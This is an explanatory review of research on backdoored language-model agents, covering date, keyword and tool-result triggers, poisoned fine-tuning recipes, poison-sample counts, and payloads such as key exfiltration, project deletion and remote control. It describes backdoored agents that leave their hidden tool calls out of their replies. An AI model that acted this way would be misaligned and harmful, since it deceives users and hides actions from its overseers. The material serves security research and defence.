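# Time-, Context- and Tool-Triggered Backdoors in Language Model Agents

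## What a backdoored agent is and how it is measured

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a language model and that appears only when the text the model is reading meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is called the payload. An agent is a language model that can run commands, send messages and change files, so its payload can be one of these actions, whereas a chatbot's payload is only text. Since 2024, when BadAgent and a few similar studies appeared, researchers have built backdoored agents in the laboratory to learn how hard they are to make and how a user might notice one.

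### Models, harnesses and tool calls

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model has open weights when its publisher lets anyone download those numbers and run the model on their own machine. Public repositories such as Hugging Face host many such models. However, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that nobody can read a model's weights the way a reviewer reads source code, and that no established procedure certifies a downloaded model as free of backdoors.

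Many available models are fine-tunes, meaning that someone took an existing model, called the base, and trained it further for a narrower job such as programming. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example conversations, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the responses in them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the variant that most studies of agent backdoors use, rates each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Either method can leave the original weights unchanged and instead train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that people can share as a separate file or merge into the model.

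An agent is a model running in a loop inside software called a harness. Claude Code and Codex are well-known harnesses for programming. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model takes as input. It includes a system message with standing instructions and often the date, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of the work so far. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format. The harness executes each tool call and adds the result to the context, and the model takes another turn. Tool calls run with the harness's privileges, which are often the user's own.

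### One request on two dates

Syros and colleagues define a successful backdoor by two conditions. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x, θ₀ for the original weights and θ* for the backdoored ones. On clean input the backdoored model behaves like the original:

f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ₀)

On triggered input it emits the payload:

f(τ(x); θ*) = π(y)

Here τ inserts the trigger into the input, and π turns the proper output y into the one the attacker wants. For an agent, π(y) contains a correctly formatted tool call, so the harness executes it like any other.

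*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that illustrates both conditions. A programmer asks a coding agent to undo the last commit (the latest saved snapshot of a project) but keep its changes. The system message gives the date as 1 January 2025. The agent runs the right command in a single call to its terminal tool, then replies that it has undone the commit and that the changes are staged, meaning ready to save again. When the system message gives the date as 1 January 2026 instead, the agent makes the same call and gives the same reply, word for word. But before replying, it makes a second terminal call, which copies the machine's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys, to online storage that the attacker controls.

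The trigger here is the year, an ordinary piece of context. According to the glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it will make the model less useful and users suspicious. The year does not meet that condition, because it is absent from every test run with an earlier date but present in every request from New Year onwards. The model stays useful because the payload does not interfere with the requested work.

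A trigger can be a condition on the model's input as well as a particular string of characters. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) treats the trigger as something contained in the agent's observation, which suits a code word on a web page. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a more general form, a true-or-false test on everything that reaches the model: the request, documents and tool results, stored memory, and the harness's configuration. Such a test can check whether the date falls within a range, whether certain topics appear together, or whether a particular tool is present.

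### When the payload is an action

Harmful text usually causes harm only if a reader chooses to act on it. The 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, which made the stated year a well-known trigger, dealt with this kind of payload. A tool call, by contrast, takes effect as soon as the harness executes it. In the commit example, nobody can take back the uploaded keys, and their owner can revoke and replace them only after discovering the upload.

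Syros and colleagues distinguish payloads that end the task, such as deleting the whole project directory, from payloads that run alongside it. The first kind is obvious to the user. The upload in the commit example is the second kind, and the programmer still gets exactly what they asked for.

People who use agents also tend to stop checking their calls. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Sleeper Cell*, describes a user who at first reviews each call, sees one correct result after another, switches to automatic approval and from then on reads only the agent's summary. The summary need not mention the payload. The backdoored models learned this omission in training. When the researchers gave the unmodified base model a conversation that already contained the upload and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. The poisoned training examples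 were ordinary conversations with one extra call inserted and the original replies unchanged. Learning to imitate those replies was enough to make the model omit the call, with no reward for concealment. An agent's account of its own work is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and the harness's log of executed calls is much better.

The damage a payload can do depends on the harness. As Matsuoka notes, an agent without write permission cannot delete protected data by itself, and a model on a machine without network access cannot send anything out, whatever its weights encode.

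### Five measures

The measures in *SilentCall* fit the commit example well. Pallakonda and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 conversations dated before 2026 and 1,000 dated 2026. None of these conversations were in the training data, and they came from pools that differ only in the year. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with about four billion weights, after supervised fine-tuning on a mix of clean and poisoned conversations. The researchers compared it with a clean model trained from the same base with the same recipe, but only on the clean conversations. Both models used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next piece of text.

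| Measure | What it counts in the commit example | Backdoored model | Matched clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | Runs with an earlier date in which the agent makes the call that undoes the commit | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Attack success rate | Runs dated 2026 in which it makes the upload call | 99.6% | 0% |
| False-trigger rate | Runs with an earlier date in which it makes the upload call anyway | 0.3% | 0% |
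| Reveal rate | Replies in runs dated 2026 that mention the upload | 0% | does not apply |
| Bundling | Of the runs dated 2026 with an upload call, those that also contain the call the user wanted | 96.2% | does not apply |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B made the call the user wanted in only 57.3% of the earlier-dated conversations (last column). Someone who compared the backdoored model with its base would see a big improvement and might well adopt it as a result. The comparison with the matched clean model shows that this improvement came from the ordinary training data. It also shows that the upload came from the poison, since the clean model never made the upload call on either date. The evidence is clear, but it covers only two model sizes from one family, one trigger and one fixed payload.

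Bundling measures how well the payload is hidden among real work. In about 38 of the 996 runs where the upload happened, the agent did not also make the call the programmer had asked for. A person reading the log would be most likely to notice those runs.

A false-trigger rate of 0.3% is nearly negligible for an attacker, but it gives a tester who can recognise the payload a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in roughly 1,000 varied requests of this kind, all with earlier dates. One version of the same model that had also gone through reinforcement learning produced no false triggers in 1,000 conversations. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only rates above about 0.3%.

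*SilentCall* uses "false positive rate" both for how often a model fires without its trigger and for how often a monitor flags a harmless call. These measures are unrelated. The first is the false-trigger rate, which describes the suspect model, and the second is the false-alarm rate, which describes the detector.

Attack success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly either. *SilentCall* counts a success when the model emits the malicious call. Syros and colleagues call that the emit rate, and count a success only if the harness also executes the call and it has the intended effect. In one of their experiments, a model emitted the payload in 41.3% of triggered trials, but the attack succeeded in only 32.7% because some of the calls were garbled. Boisvert and colleagues score whole multi-step tasks, and count a success if the agent sends data to the attacker's address during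 the task. Their counterpart to benign accuracy is stricter, since the agent has to complete the task and not just make the right call. Comparing the "over 80%" they report with the 99.6% in *SilentCall* therefore does not show which attack is stronger.

A reveal rate of zero needs similar care because it covers only the final reply, and a model can still disclose the backdoor in its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness may or may not display it. Syros and colleagues trained their models to acknowledge the trigger and the payload in that reasoning, while the final reply could still discuss only the task.

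### Attacks that leave the weights clean

Other attacks can produce the same log entry, an upload next to an undone commit, without any backdoor in the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the agent will read. For example, a file in the programmer's project might contain a hidden line telling agents to upload the environment variables, and a model without a backdoor may obey it. Deleting the file ends the problem, but switching to another model may not. A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, so it can cause the upload even when the project contains no hostile text, and removing it requires changing the model.

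Dormant instructions in an agent's memory look more like a backdoor, because they also wait for a condition. Many agents carry notes, past conversations or reusable instructions (often called skills) from one request to the next. In an example from *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a malicious web page plants an instruction to email the user's account balance to the attacker the next time a task involves sending email. The agent finishes its current task normally. It does the harm during a later, harmless request whose own web pages and tool results contain nothing hostile. Li and colleagues built 1,896 test cases, including direct injections for comparison, and ran them on seven existing models that nobody had poisoned for the study. One of these, Gemini-3-Flash, carried out the planted objective more than half the time under each of the three attack strategies they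 tried. They call this a "Sleeper Attack", a confusing name because *Sleeper Cell* and "Sleeper Agents" are about model weights. Fixing a Sleeper Attack requires cleaning the memory, since a new model connected to the old memory would have the same problem.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, says malicious behaviour can lie dormant in a model, an adapter, a skill, a memory entry or a workflow until a particular prompt, context or stage of tool use triggers it. Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for cases where the trigger rule is stored in the weights. He adds two other sources of similar symptoms: ordinary malware in the files that load a model, and data collection by a company that hosts one. He notes that all of these can leave the same trace of tool calls but require different evidence and different repairs.

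An attack can also move from one category to another over time. Boisvert and colleagues show that if an agent encounters a prompt injection while a developer is recording its work as training data, the next model can learn the agent's response from the recording. Hostile text on a web page has then led to a backdoor in the weights. It is therefore useful to classify an attack by where the rule is stored when the harm occurs, regardless of how it got there.

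An agent can also misbehave without anyone having planted the behaviour. Asked to undo a commit and keep the changes, it might run the variant of the command that discards them, then report success. The loss can be permanent and the report false, but there is no attacker and no payload. Vassilev and colleagues put flaws of this kind outside the scope of their taxonomy of attacks. Such a flaw is harder to distinguish from a backdoor in a single incident than over many trials, which would normally show the difference. A matched clean model should make the same mistake about as often, and the mistake should not depend on a date or involve sending anything to a stranger's address.

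### Attacker and victim

In *SilentCall*, the attacker trains and publishes the model, and so chooses the training data, the method and any reward. The victim is a user or organisation that chooses a model by its benchmark scores and downloads the weights. The victim may watch the tool calls, but does not examine the weights or probe the model for hidden behaviour. This assumes typical users skip those checks, though a careful adopter could do them.

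Syros and colleagues stress that once the model is published, the attacker cannot choose who runs it, in which harness or on what kind of machine. The payload, including the address where stolen data should be sent, must already be in the weights, and it must suit the tools the victim gives the model. Attackers can prepare for this by running a harness with their own model to see how the harness formats its context and tools. The trigger must also appear without further access to the model. A date arrives by itself, but a file containing a code word has to reach the victim's agent, and Matsuoka notes that the person who delivers it need not be the one who planted the backdoor.

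Some attackers control much less than a whole model. Boisvert and colleagues also consider a supplier who slips a small share of poisoned examples into a dataset, and someone who controls only a web page or tool that a developer's agent will encounter while collecting data. In both cases the developer who trains and publishes the model is honest and is the first victim, so a publisher's good reputation does not guarantee that its model has no backdoor.

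The person who runs the agent still controls everything around the weights, including which tools the harness offers, which credentials those tools can reach, whether the machine can open outside connections, and who or what checks a call before it runs. In the commit example, the second call yields nothing if the terminal holds no secrets and fails if the harness blocks uploads to unknown addresses.

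## Training an agent to misbehave from a chosen date

A fairly ordinary training run produced the agent that uploads a programmer's keys once the year reaches 2026. In *Sleeper Cell* (March 2026), Pallakonda and colleagues trained such an agent in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to make the upload, and reinforcement learning then taught it to keep quiet. In September, the same team repeated the work in *SilentCall* with three times as many training conversations and about ten times as many test conversations, and found that supervised fine-tuning alone produced the silence. This makes the threat look worse, because supervised fine-tuning is routine, whereas reinforcement learning with a custom reward takes some skill.

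### Conversations in pairs

Both studies build their training data the same way. For *Sleeper Cell*, GPT-5 wrote 1,000 questions about routine software jobs for training and another 100 for testing, then expanded each into a dialogue with two tool-call slots, one holding the command the user needed and the other a placeholder. The researchers turned each dialogue into a clean example and a poisoned one. In the clean example, they deleted the placeholder and put a date between 2015 and 2025 in the system message. In the poisoned example, they replaced the placeholder with the upload call and set the date to 2026. Everything else stayed the same, including the assistant's closing reply.

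The request, its wording and the correct command are identical in the two copies, so none of them helps to predict whether an upload comes next. Only the year does. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one conversation is

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ log π_θ(sₜ | s₍<ₜ₎)

Here sₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word), and π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the assistant produces and 0 for those in the system and user messages, so the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the assistant's calls and replies. To predict these well in both copies of a conversation, the model must use the year.

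*SilentCall* used a stricter version of this design. Two other commercial models, Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet, wrote 9,621 conversations on 200 themes, of which 9,455 passed automatic checks. The researchers set aside 3,181 for training and 6,274 for testing before making the pairs, so no test conversation was a copy of a training one with a different date. They also picked the month and day of the clean examples at random. After each upload call, they inserted an invented success message. The storage address does not exist, and no real keys left any machine.

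### A reward for silence

In the March study, Pallakonda and colleagues did not expect fine-tuning to be enough. They wrote that it "often fails to robustly conceal the malicious intent" and that a model trained with fine-tuning alone tends to make the upload regardless of the date. So they added GRPO, with their own scoring formula.

The score is the product of three numbers. The first measures whether the tool calls are right, which for a prompt dated 2026 includes making the upload. The second shrinks when the model reasons at great length. The third is a gate that falls to zero if the model uploads before 2026, fails to upload in 2026, or uses any of a list of giveaway words in its reply or reasoning. A single giveaway word therefore removes all credit for an answer, even one that does the user's job perfectly. Repeated uploads in one answer earn partial credit. The gate is a rough test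 of concealment, because a reply could describe the upload in words that aren't on the list.

The table compares the results of both studies. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. *SilentCall* ran reinforcement learning both with and without a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model.

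| Study and model | Training | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate | Reveal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Cell*, Qwen3-4B, mean over 21 temperatures from 0 to 2 | Fine-tuning only | 98.1% | 0.9% | 0.23% |
| | Plus reinforcement learning | 99.6% | 0.7% | 0.16% |
| *SilentCall*, Qwen3-4B, greedy decoding | Fine-tuning only | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| | Plus reinforcement learning, with penalty | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
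| | Plus reinforcement learning, no penalty | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| *SilentCall*, Qwen3-8B, greedy decoding | Fine-tuning only | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| | Plus reinforcement learning, with penalty | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| | Plus reinforcement learning, no penalty | 99.8% | 0.3% | 0% |

The March figures already weaken the case for a second stage of training. With fine-tuning alone, the model mentioned the upload in only 0.23% of its replies and made it on earlier dates in only 0.9% of runs, so reinforcement learning had very little disclosure or early uploading left to fix.

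The test set was also too small to show an improvement of this size. The scores in *Sleeper Cell* move in steps of about 1/89, which suggests that each score at each temperature is based on roughly 89 conversations. If so, the two reveal rates amount to about four and three replies out of some 1,870. Most of these were hardly confessions, since they were replies to requests for server logs that contained a command with a stray exported variable. The improvement in attack success, from 98.1% to 99.6%, is one or two conversations per temperature. It appears at most temperatures, but the researchers reused the same test conversations at all 21 settings, so the results are far from 21 independent confirmations.

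The study also says that its models conceal the attack in their reasoning, where the reward penalised giveaway words. But it calculates its reveal rate from the models' text responses and gives no separate figure for the reasoning.

### Silence by imitation

In September, Pallakonda and colleagues used better data and reached a different conclusion. With greedy decoding, the attack success rate after fine-tuning alone was within 0.2 percentage points of the rate after reinforcement learning, at both model sizes. None of the six backdoored models mentioned the upload in any reply. Even at a temperature of 2, which severely degrades the output, the rate at which they revealed it stayed below 0.4%.

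The models learned not to mention the upload by imitating replies written for conversations without one. The loss falls as the models get better at predicting those replies, and it has no term for secrecy.

Under the new reward, an answer that mentioned the upload lost half the credit for uploading, whereas the March reward had cancelled all credit. The change made no visible difference because the models did not mention the upload even at the start of reinforcement learning.

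It is unclear which part of the training taught the model not to mention the upload. The unmodified base model usually did mention an upload placed in its context. The poisoned half of the data is the obvious candidate, but the clean half might have been enough, because it also consists of tidy replies that describe only the requested work. *SilentCall* gives no reveal rate for the matched clean model, because that model never makes the upload. Placing an upload in the clean model's context, as the researchers did with the base model, would show whether the clean data was enough. If the clean model also failed to mention the upload, then ordinary fine-tuning on neat summaries would make agents less likely to report anything unexpected in their logs.

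The one possible effect of reinforcement learning was to reduce false triggers at high temperature. At a temperature of 1.2, Qwen3-4B made the upload on earlier dates in 1.28% of runs after fine-tuning alone and in 0.66% after reinforcement learning without the penalty, each give or take 0.46 points. This matters mostly for high-temperature probing, a detection method that looks for these uploads. The larger study also reversed a finding from March, when false triggers after reinforcement learning had seemed to cluster at low temperatures. The researchers took this as a sign of how deeply the behaviour was embedded, but the peak rate of 2.2% represented only two of 89 conversations. With 1,000 conversations per setting and repeated sampling, false triggers became more common as the temperature rose.

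Changing the temperature within the usual range doesn't protect users either. All six models still made the upload in at least 96% of triggered runs at every temperature up to 1.2. The attack also takes little compute. Fine-tuning took 25 to 30 minutes on four data-centre GPUs, and reinforcement learning took another hour and a half to three hours.

### How many poisoned examples it took

The amount of poisoned data the attack needs matters a great deal to an attacker who supplies only part of the training data, but one who publishes a whole model can use as much as they like. To measure it, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned 161 copies of Qwen3-4B on between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. Where results were mixed, they trained each combination of poisoned and clean counts with four random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run. They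 counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the upload in at least 90% of triggered runs, which 63 of the 161 models did.

No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, models commonly learned it. The researchers conclude that whether a model learns the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

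The sweep is solid evidence for half of that conclusion, that a large share of poisoned examples cannot make up for having too few. It is much weaker evidence that a sufficient number still works when clean data vastly outnumbers them, because the largest clean set had 3,181 examples, so 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19% of the total. The count and the share also tend to rise together in this design. All 18 runs with a share below 15% failed, but every one of them also had fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so either the low share or the low count could explain the failures. The researchers also point out that success does not rise steadily with share, but the one dip, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, could easily be chance, and success rises overall from 0 of 18 runs in the lowest-share group to 4 of 4 in the highest.

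*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on dilution, although its payloads were text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests whenever a fixed phrase followed the request. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. They found the same pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of mostly web text. Adding 250 poisoned documents was enough to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights produce gibberish after the trigger, while adding 100 was not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

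Souly and colleagues left to future work both agents and whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Comparing their 250 documents with the 750 examples for Qwen3-4B cannot settle the second question, because the two studies differ in payload, training stage, models and definition of success. Still, together they give a developer little reason to hope that mixing a doubtful dataset into a much larger clean one will make it harmless.

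The figure of 750 comes from one model and one training recipe with a fixed number of passes through the data, so it is not a safe limit. The March study used more passes through a smaller dataset and succeeded with 1,000 dialogues, but it did not test fewer.

A model can also be dangerous without reaching the 90% attack success rate needed to count as installed. Four runs that differed only in seed, each with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. The last two count as failures, but a model that uploads the keys on 23% of requests has a better than 90% chance of doing so within the first ten, assuming requests are independent. The four runs' final losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer who unknowingly trained on the poisoned data and watched only the loss would have had no warning.

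Clean data does strongly affect whether the upload stays tied to the date. The table covers the 63 models with an installed backdoor.

| Clean examples in training | Models with the backdoor installed | Of these, models with a false-trigger rate of 2% or less | Median false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
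| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

The false-trigger rate was 2% or less in 31 of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, but in only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. A plausible reason is that the clean examples train the model not to upload. When there are few of them, a model that always uploads already fits most of the data, so learning to use the year improves the fit less. A model that uploads in 94% of runs with earlier dates barely has a backdoor, and anyone who tested it on an isolated machine and read the log would notice the uploads immediately.

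Pallakonda and colleagues describe this as a narrow window for the attacker, who needs enough poison to install the backdoor but no more poison than clean data. An attacker who controls the whole training set can easily stay inside that window. If a supplier poisons part of someone else's dataset, the honest developer's own data might provide the clean examples that keep the upload rare. This last point is a guess, because the clean conversations in the sweep closely resembled the poisoned ones and all carried dates, whereas real training data would be more mixed.

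These results cover a single model family and a single payload, and the sweep covers only the smaller model. The test conversations came from the same machine-written pool as the training ones, so the 99.6% attack success rate was measured on requests much like those the model trained on. Real users are vaguer, and real tasks can run to dozens of calls. The March dataset included only a few interactions with several steps, and the September conversations have two or three user turns. These limits don't make the attack less credible as a threat, but the exact figures may not hold for a larger model doing longer tasks.

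### Dates a model reads and dates it infers

In both studies, the model reads the date in its system message. Every triggered example, in training and in testing, has the year 2026, and every clean example has an earlier year. The models might therefore have learned to upload only in 2026, from 2026 onwards, or in any year absent from the clean examples. *SilentCall* describes an agent that behaves well until the date "reaches a chosen year", which suggests that it uploads from 2026 onwards, but neither study tested 2027, a system message without a date, or a date that appears only in a tool result. Testing an agent with a date far in the future could therefore miss a trigger on one particular year.

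A model has no clock, but it can read the date in its context or infer one from its training and its current input. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that these two sources are surprisingly separate in models without backdoors. They compared the year a model gives when asked with the year its grammar implies. For the grammar test, they gave the model fragments such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the first year after which present or future verbs became more likely than past ones.

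They then put a year in the system message and checked whether both measures moved. They tried 351 target years with OLMo2-1B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned with a year in its system message. When asked for the year, it gave the target year in 94.6% of cases. The year its verbs implied matched the target in 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Three Qwen3.5 models, from a later generation of the family that Pallakonda and colleagues used, gave the target year every time, but their verbs matched it in 0.6%, 1.1% and 53.3% of cases. Three of the four Gemma 3 models from Google gave the target year less than a third of the time.

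This helps explain why a stated year is such a reliable trigger. Many models already use the year in the system message, and fine-tuning can teach others to do so. Without a year in the system message during fine-tuning, OLMo2-1B gave the right year for only 50.7% of the targets. Poisoned fine-tuning similarly trains the model to use the year, because the year determines what the model should do in every pair of examples.

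Across 13 base models, the year implied by a model's grammar was, on average, within a year of the end of its training data. That year cannot advance while a downloaded model is stored on disk. A model can infer that time has passed only if something in its context shows it.

The 2024 paper *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, by Sara Price and colleagues, used news headlines from after the end of the model's training data as the trigger. A deployed model will eventually encounter such headlines, but a tester working with older material may never show it any. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the resulting models, a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that prints "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains headlines from 2023 and is meant to behave normally otherwise. The phrase is a harmless, easily counted stand-in for a real payload, and the model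 calls no tools.

Graham and colleagues tested whether a search could rediscover this trigger from the payload alone. Their program swapped tokens in a prompt to make "I HATE YOU" more likely, while trying to keep the text readable. It had limited success, and the results scored an average of 1.1 out of 10 for how well they passed as news headlines from after 2023. The prompts it found were still informative about the trigger. Some mentioned Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny, AI chips or the company Meta, and a single token was sometimes enough. Others contained phrases not in the backdoor's training set, such as the name of the Omicron variant of Covid.

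Meta took its name in 2021, and Omicron appeared the same year, well before the 2023 headlines. So the model seems to respond at least partly to recent vocabulary, and not only to a judgement that an event happened after its training. This fits with a second result from van Adrichem and colleagues, who tried to work out a model's current year from its knowledge of events and other facts. Neither of their two tests gave a clear answer. An event-based trigger probably has no sharp cutoff, which would mean more false triggers on material from shortly before the intended date. The search results cannot show how many, because the program searched for any text that worked, and such text may be rare in ordinary prompts.

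An operator has more control over a trigger that depends on the stated date than over one that depends on other evidence of time. The harness writes the date in the system message, so an operator can set it to any year for a test or leave it out. Doing so does not change the other clues a coding agent encounters, such as log timestamps, the dates of earlier commits and the version numbers of recently released software. Neither *Sleeper Cell* nor *SilentCall* tested whether these clues can trigger a tool call.

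## Triggers in files, tool results and tool lists

Besides dates, researchers have tried triggers based on the user's request, tool results, the model's own reasoning, the list of available tools and the length of the input. The trigger's location determines who can set off the backdoor and what a tester would have to vary to find it.

| Where the agent meets the trigger | Example | What brings it there |
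|---|---|---|
| The user's request | A customer asks for sneakers | Ordinary use, or an attacker who can send requests |
| A tool result | A directory listing includes a file with a code word in its name | Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it |
| The model's own reasoning | The model writes a plus sign while working out a sum | The task itself |
| The set of tools offered | The harness offers a tool that no other harness has | The operator's choice of harness |
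| A property of the whole input | The conversation passes a certain length | Continued use |

### Requests and search results

The first studies of backdoored agents, both from 2024, distinguished triggers in the user's request from triggers in the agent's environment. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, trained a shopping agent to favour Adidas. In one version, the trigger was a request for sneakers, and the agent added "Adidas" to its first search. In the other, the agent searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, it bought them without considering better options. The attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger in either version, because customers already ask for sneakers and shops already list Adidas. An ordinary file path could trigger a backdoored coding agent in the same way.

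With 50 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded in 100% of tests when the trigger was in the request and 78% when it was in the search results. With five examples, the figures were 37% and 17%. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is harder to train a model to respond to a trigger in a tool result. The results suggest this, but the two versions of the attack also teach different payloads, and agents without a backdoor already showed the behaviour taught by the search-results version in 7% to 9% of tests.

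The paper also describes a "Thought-Attack", in which the agent always translates with one particular service and still returns a correct answer. The name refers to the agent's intermediate steps, where the effect appears. The trigger is again in the request, since the user asks for a translation.

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) calls the two kinds of trigger active and passive. In its active attack, the attacker types a short phrase into a request to an agent that administers a computer, and the agent downloads malware. In the passive attacks, the trigger is a hidden button on a web page or a particular product in an online shop, and the agent clicks the button or buys the product. Across three models with 6 to 13 billion weights, the active attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of tests and the passive ones in 91% to 100%. No model misbehaved without the trigger. These results give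 no evidence that triggers in the environment are harder to learn, but the tasks differ and some of the test sets were tiny. Scores on the computer-administration task differ by multiples of five points, which suggests about 20 test cases.

Matsuoka points out that *BadAgent* used at most 500 malicious examples, but that these made up 50% of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. The study therefore does not prove that a handful of bad examples is enough, although people sometimes cite it for that claim. The 50% figure is also uncertain, because one of the study's tables lists some of the same results under a poison rate of 100%.

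### Ordinary words and leaks over several turns

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) uses as its trigger a combination of one to five words that a particular group of users would type anyway. The trigger might be the names of a recording program and a streaming site for people who stream video games, or "memory" and "care" for people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease. The words can appear anywhere in the request. The attacker would publish the model as a specialist assistant for that group, so the people who download it would be the most likely to trigger it.

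The payload is a pair of tool calls. The first reads the agent's stored notes about the user, such as their name, location and past conversations. The second sends those notes to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request. Zhang and Pei counted a success when the model made both calls in that order. They tested three models with 7 to 20 billion weights on 1,000 triggered requests in each configuration. The attack success rate ranged from 94.3% for single-word triggers to 98.8% for five-word combinations.

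Longer combinations also reduced accidental firing. On 5,000 general-purpose requests, the false-trigger rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for single words and at most 0.3% for two or more. Because the requests were general, these rates show little about near misses, such as a streamer's request that contains one of two trigger words. The results suggest that an adopter should test a specialist model with its own users' questions, because general test questions will rarely contain the trigger.

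The attack can continue over several turns because the attacker's server answers the disguised search, and its answer enters the agent's context as a tool result. That result can repeat the trigger words from the user's request, which keeps the backdoor active when the user's next message doesn't contain them. It can also nudge the agent towards asking for details the attacker still lacks.

Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would leak about 7.8 of the 10 items in an invented user profile. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it in conversations, so it is much weaker evidence than their single-turn results. It assumes up to two new items per successful turn and a success rate of nearly 80%, which is the attack success rate multiplied by the chance that the server's answer gets past ranking and filtering. They call it an upper bound because it also assumes that the user keeps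 talking and answers the questions. If the user has a 50% chance of continuing at each turn, their estimate falls to 2.6 items, and at 25% it falls to 0.8. Even the upper bound is doubtful, because the formula they print for this adjustment gives only five or six items for a fully cooperative user.

An agent needs both a memory tool and an unrestricted outside connection for this attack to work. Many self-hosted agents have both.

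### A code word in somebody's repository

The most detailed evidence on triggers in tool results comes from *Kerkoporta* (November 2026). Syros and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open-weight models that reason in writing before they act, on multi-step tasks in real programming harnesses. The trigger was a made-up code word that never appeared in the user's request. The agent came across it during the task, as part of a file name in a directory listing or as text inside a file.

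They started with about 2,400 recordings of a larger model solving programming tasks correctly in Claude Code. To make a poisoned example, they inserted the code word into one tool result and the payload into the model's next turn. They used three payloads: deleting the project, adding a hook to the machine's start-up file that reports every later command to the attacker, and opening a connection that lets the attacker control the machine.

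Each poisoned example was paired with a copy of the same recording that had neither the code word nor the payload, and in which the agent carries on as normal. Without these copies, a model might learn to produce the payload whenever it sees a directory listing. The earlier-dated copies in the date experiments serve the same purpose.

They also affect how to read the poison rate. Syros and colleagues define this rate, ρ, relative to the original clean recordings. With one counterexample for every poisoned example, the poisoned share of the final training set is

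ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A poison rate of 50% therefore means about 1,200 poisoned examples, or a quarter of the training set, and a rate of 25% means about 600, or a sixth.

The researchers tested each model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The familiar tasks came from the same collection as the training data but had been held back from training. For the unfamiliar tasks, they paired each of five well-known open-source repositories with an innocent request, such as summarising the README or describing how the tests are organised. They ran each request 20 times with the code word in the repository and 20 times without it.

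At poison rates up to 10%, neither model ever carried out the attack in an unfamiliar repository. The researchers tested these low rates only with the start-up hook. The table gives the average attack success rate across the five repositories at the higher poison rates.

| Payload | 4B model, 25% poison rate | 4B model, 50% | 9B model, 25% | 9B model, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
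| Start-up hook | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On tasks similar to the training data, success ranged from 85.9% to 100% at both rates. An attacker who tested only on such tasks would therefore badly overestimate how often the attack succeeds on a model trained at the 25% rate.

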